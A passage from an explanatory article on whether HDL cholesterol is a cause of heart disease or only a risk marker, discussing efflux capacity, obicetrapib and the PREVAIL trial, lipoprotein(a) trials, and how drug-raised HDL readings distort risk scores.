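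### Quantity and function

*Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* discusses a different measure, cholesterol efflux capacity, which describes how well a person's HDL draws cholesterol out of cells. The standard HDL test measures how much cholesterol the particles contain, so it could miss a difference in how well they work. A high result could mean that the particles are collecting more cholesterol, or that they can't unload it.

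Thomas and colleagues suggest, according to Allayee, that the LIPG variants help HDL remove cholesterol from the artery wall, while the LCAT variants only load more cholesterol into each particle. This could explain why the results for the two genes differ, but Allayee adds that the idea still needs direct experimental evidence.

Voight and colleagues mention a study in which people with a higher efflux capacity had less coronary disease. But they warn that this is also an association, and that a measure of HDL function could turn out to be as indirect a marker as HDL cholesterol. A later trial, AEGIS-II, tested the idea more directly by giving 18,219 patients who had just had a heart attack four weekly infusions of either a placebo or apolipoprotein A-I, which increases efflux capacity. After 90 days, the ratio of event rates was 0.93 (0.81 to 1.05). This doesn't rule out a modest benefit,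 or a larger one from longer treatment, but so far no trial has shown that improving HDL function prevents heart attacks.

### CETP inhibitors as LDL drugs

Drug companies originally developed CETP inhibitors mainly to raise HDL cholesterol. The newest, obicetrapib, is a treatment for high LDL cholesterol. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports on a conference talk that recommended these drugs for high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL targets. *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a poster on the website of obicetrapib's maker, attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL cholesterol, not higher HDL cholesterol.

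The European Commission approved obicetrapib in September 2026. According to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), the company must still submit the final results of PREVAIL, a trial testing whether the drug prevents heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

*Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) gives a first indication by pooling one year of data on 2,884 patients from earlier trials. HDL cholesterol rose by 140 per cent on the drug and LDL cholesterol fell by 37.8 per cent, according to ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's lipid lowering effect improves cardiovascular event risk*. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), the drug's maker, reports a 23 per cent reduction in cardiovascular events and attributes 84.5 per cent of it to lower LDL cholesterol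 and lower lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached.

The 84.5 per cent is much less certain than it looks, partly because only 123 patients had an event. With so few events, even two groups of equal size would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 1.10 for the ratio of event rates. That interval includes 1, so the benefit that the analysis divides up may not exist. The analysis also relies on adjustment, because the trials randomised the drug and not the cholesterol levels that patients reached while taking it.

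PREVAIL is much larger, with more than 9,500 patients. NewAmsterdam Pharma planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* reports that the company expects the trial to finish by the end of 2027 if it doesn't stop early.

A benefit in PREVAIL would not by itself support the HDL hypothesis, because obicetrapib also lowers LDL cholesterol. In the earlier trials, LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL more on obicetrapib than on placebo, which should reduce events by about 18 per cent (0.78^(30/38) ≈ 0.82). If the reduction in PREVAIL is close to that, the fall in LDL cholesterol would be enough to explain it. A much larger reduction might point to an effect of HDL cholesterol, although lipoprotein(a) could account for some of it.

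### Marker, cause and treatment target

A risk marker is a variable that helps predict a disease, while a treatment target is one that doctors can change to prevent or treat it. HDL cholesterol is clearly a marker, but six large trials give little reason to use it as a target. Lipoprotein(a) shows that a variable can fail as a target even when genetic evidence suggests it is a cause.

Voight and colleagues tested ten LDL variants individually. The one with the largest effect, a 72 per cent increase in the odds of a heart attack, was in the gene for lipoprotein(a). The Lp(a)HORIZON trial, presented in November 2026, tested the drug pelacarsen in 8,323 people who already had cardiovascular disease. The drug lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78 per cent on average, but Campbell reports no significant reduction in cardiovascular events.

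Ray still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause of heart disease. The drug may have been given too late or for too short a time, or it may work only in people whose other risk factors are uncontrolled. Mendelian randomisation compares people whose levels have differed since birth, while a trial changes the level for a few years, often after the arteries are diseased. The same caution applies to HDL cholesterol. Lifelong higher levels could have a small benefit, like the one Thomas and colleagues estimated, even though raising HDL cholesterol late in life brought no clear benefit of its own in the drug trials.

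The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) nevertheless urges everyone to have their lipoprotein(a) measured, because it helps estimate their risk. HDL cholesterol can stay in risk scores for the same reason. A risk score is a prediction, like the renewal forecast. If low HDL cholesterol reflects years of high triglycerides or poor general health, it helps a doctor identify patients who need a statin or treatment for high blood pressure. Removing it because it isn't a cause would make the score less accurate.

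The score relies on HDL cholesterol having the same causes as it had in the cohorts. Suppose a patient with an HDL cholesterol of 40 mg/dL has a 10 per cent risk of a heart attack, and a drug like anacetrapib raises the reading to 83. A score that extended the cohort association to the new reading would give a risk of about 4 per cent, while the REVEAL result suggests about 9. The drug has raised the reading without removing most of the problems that a low reading indicates. A doctor would get a better estimate by entering the patient's HDL cholesterol from before the treatment.
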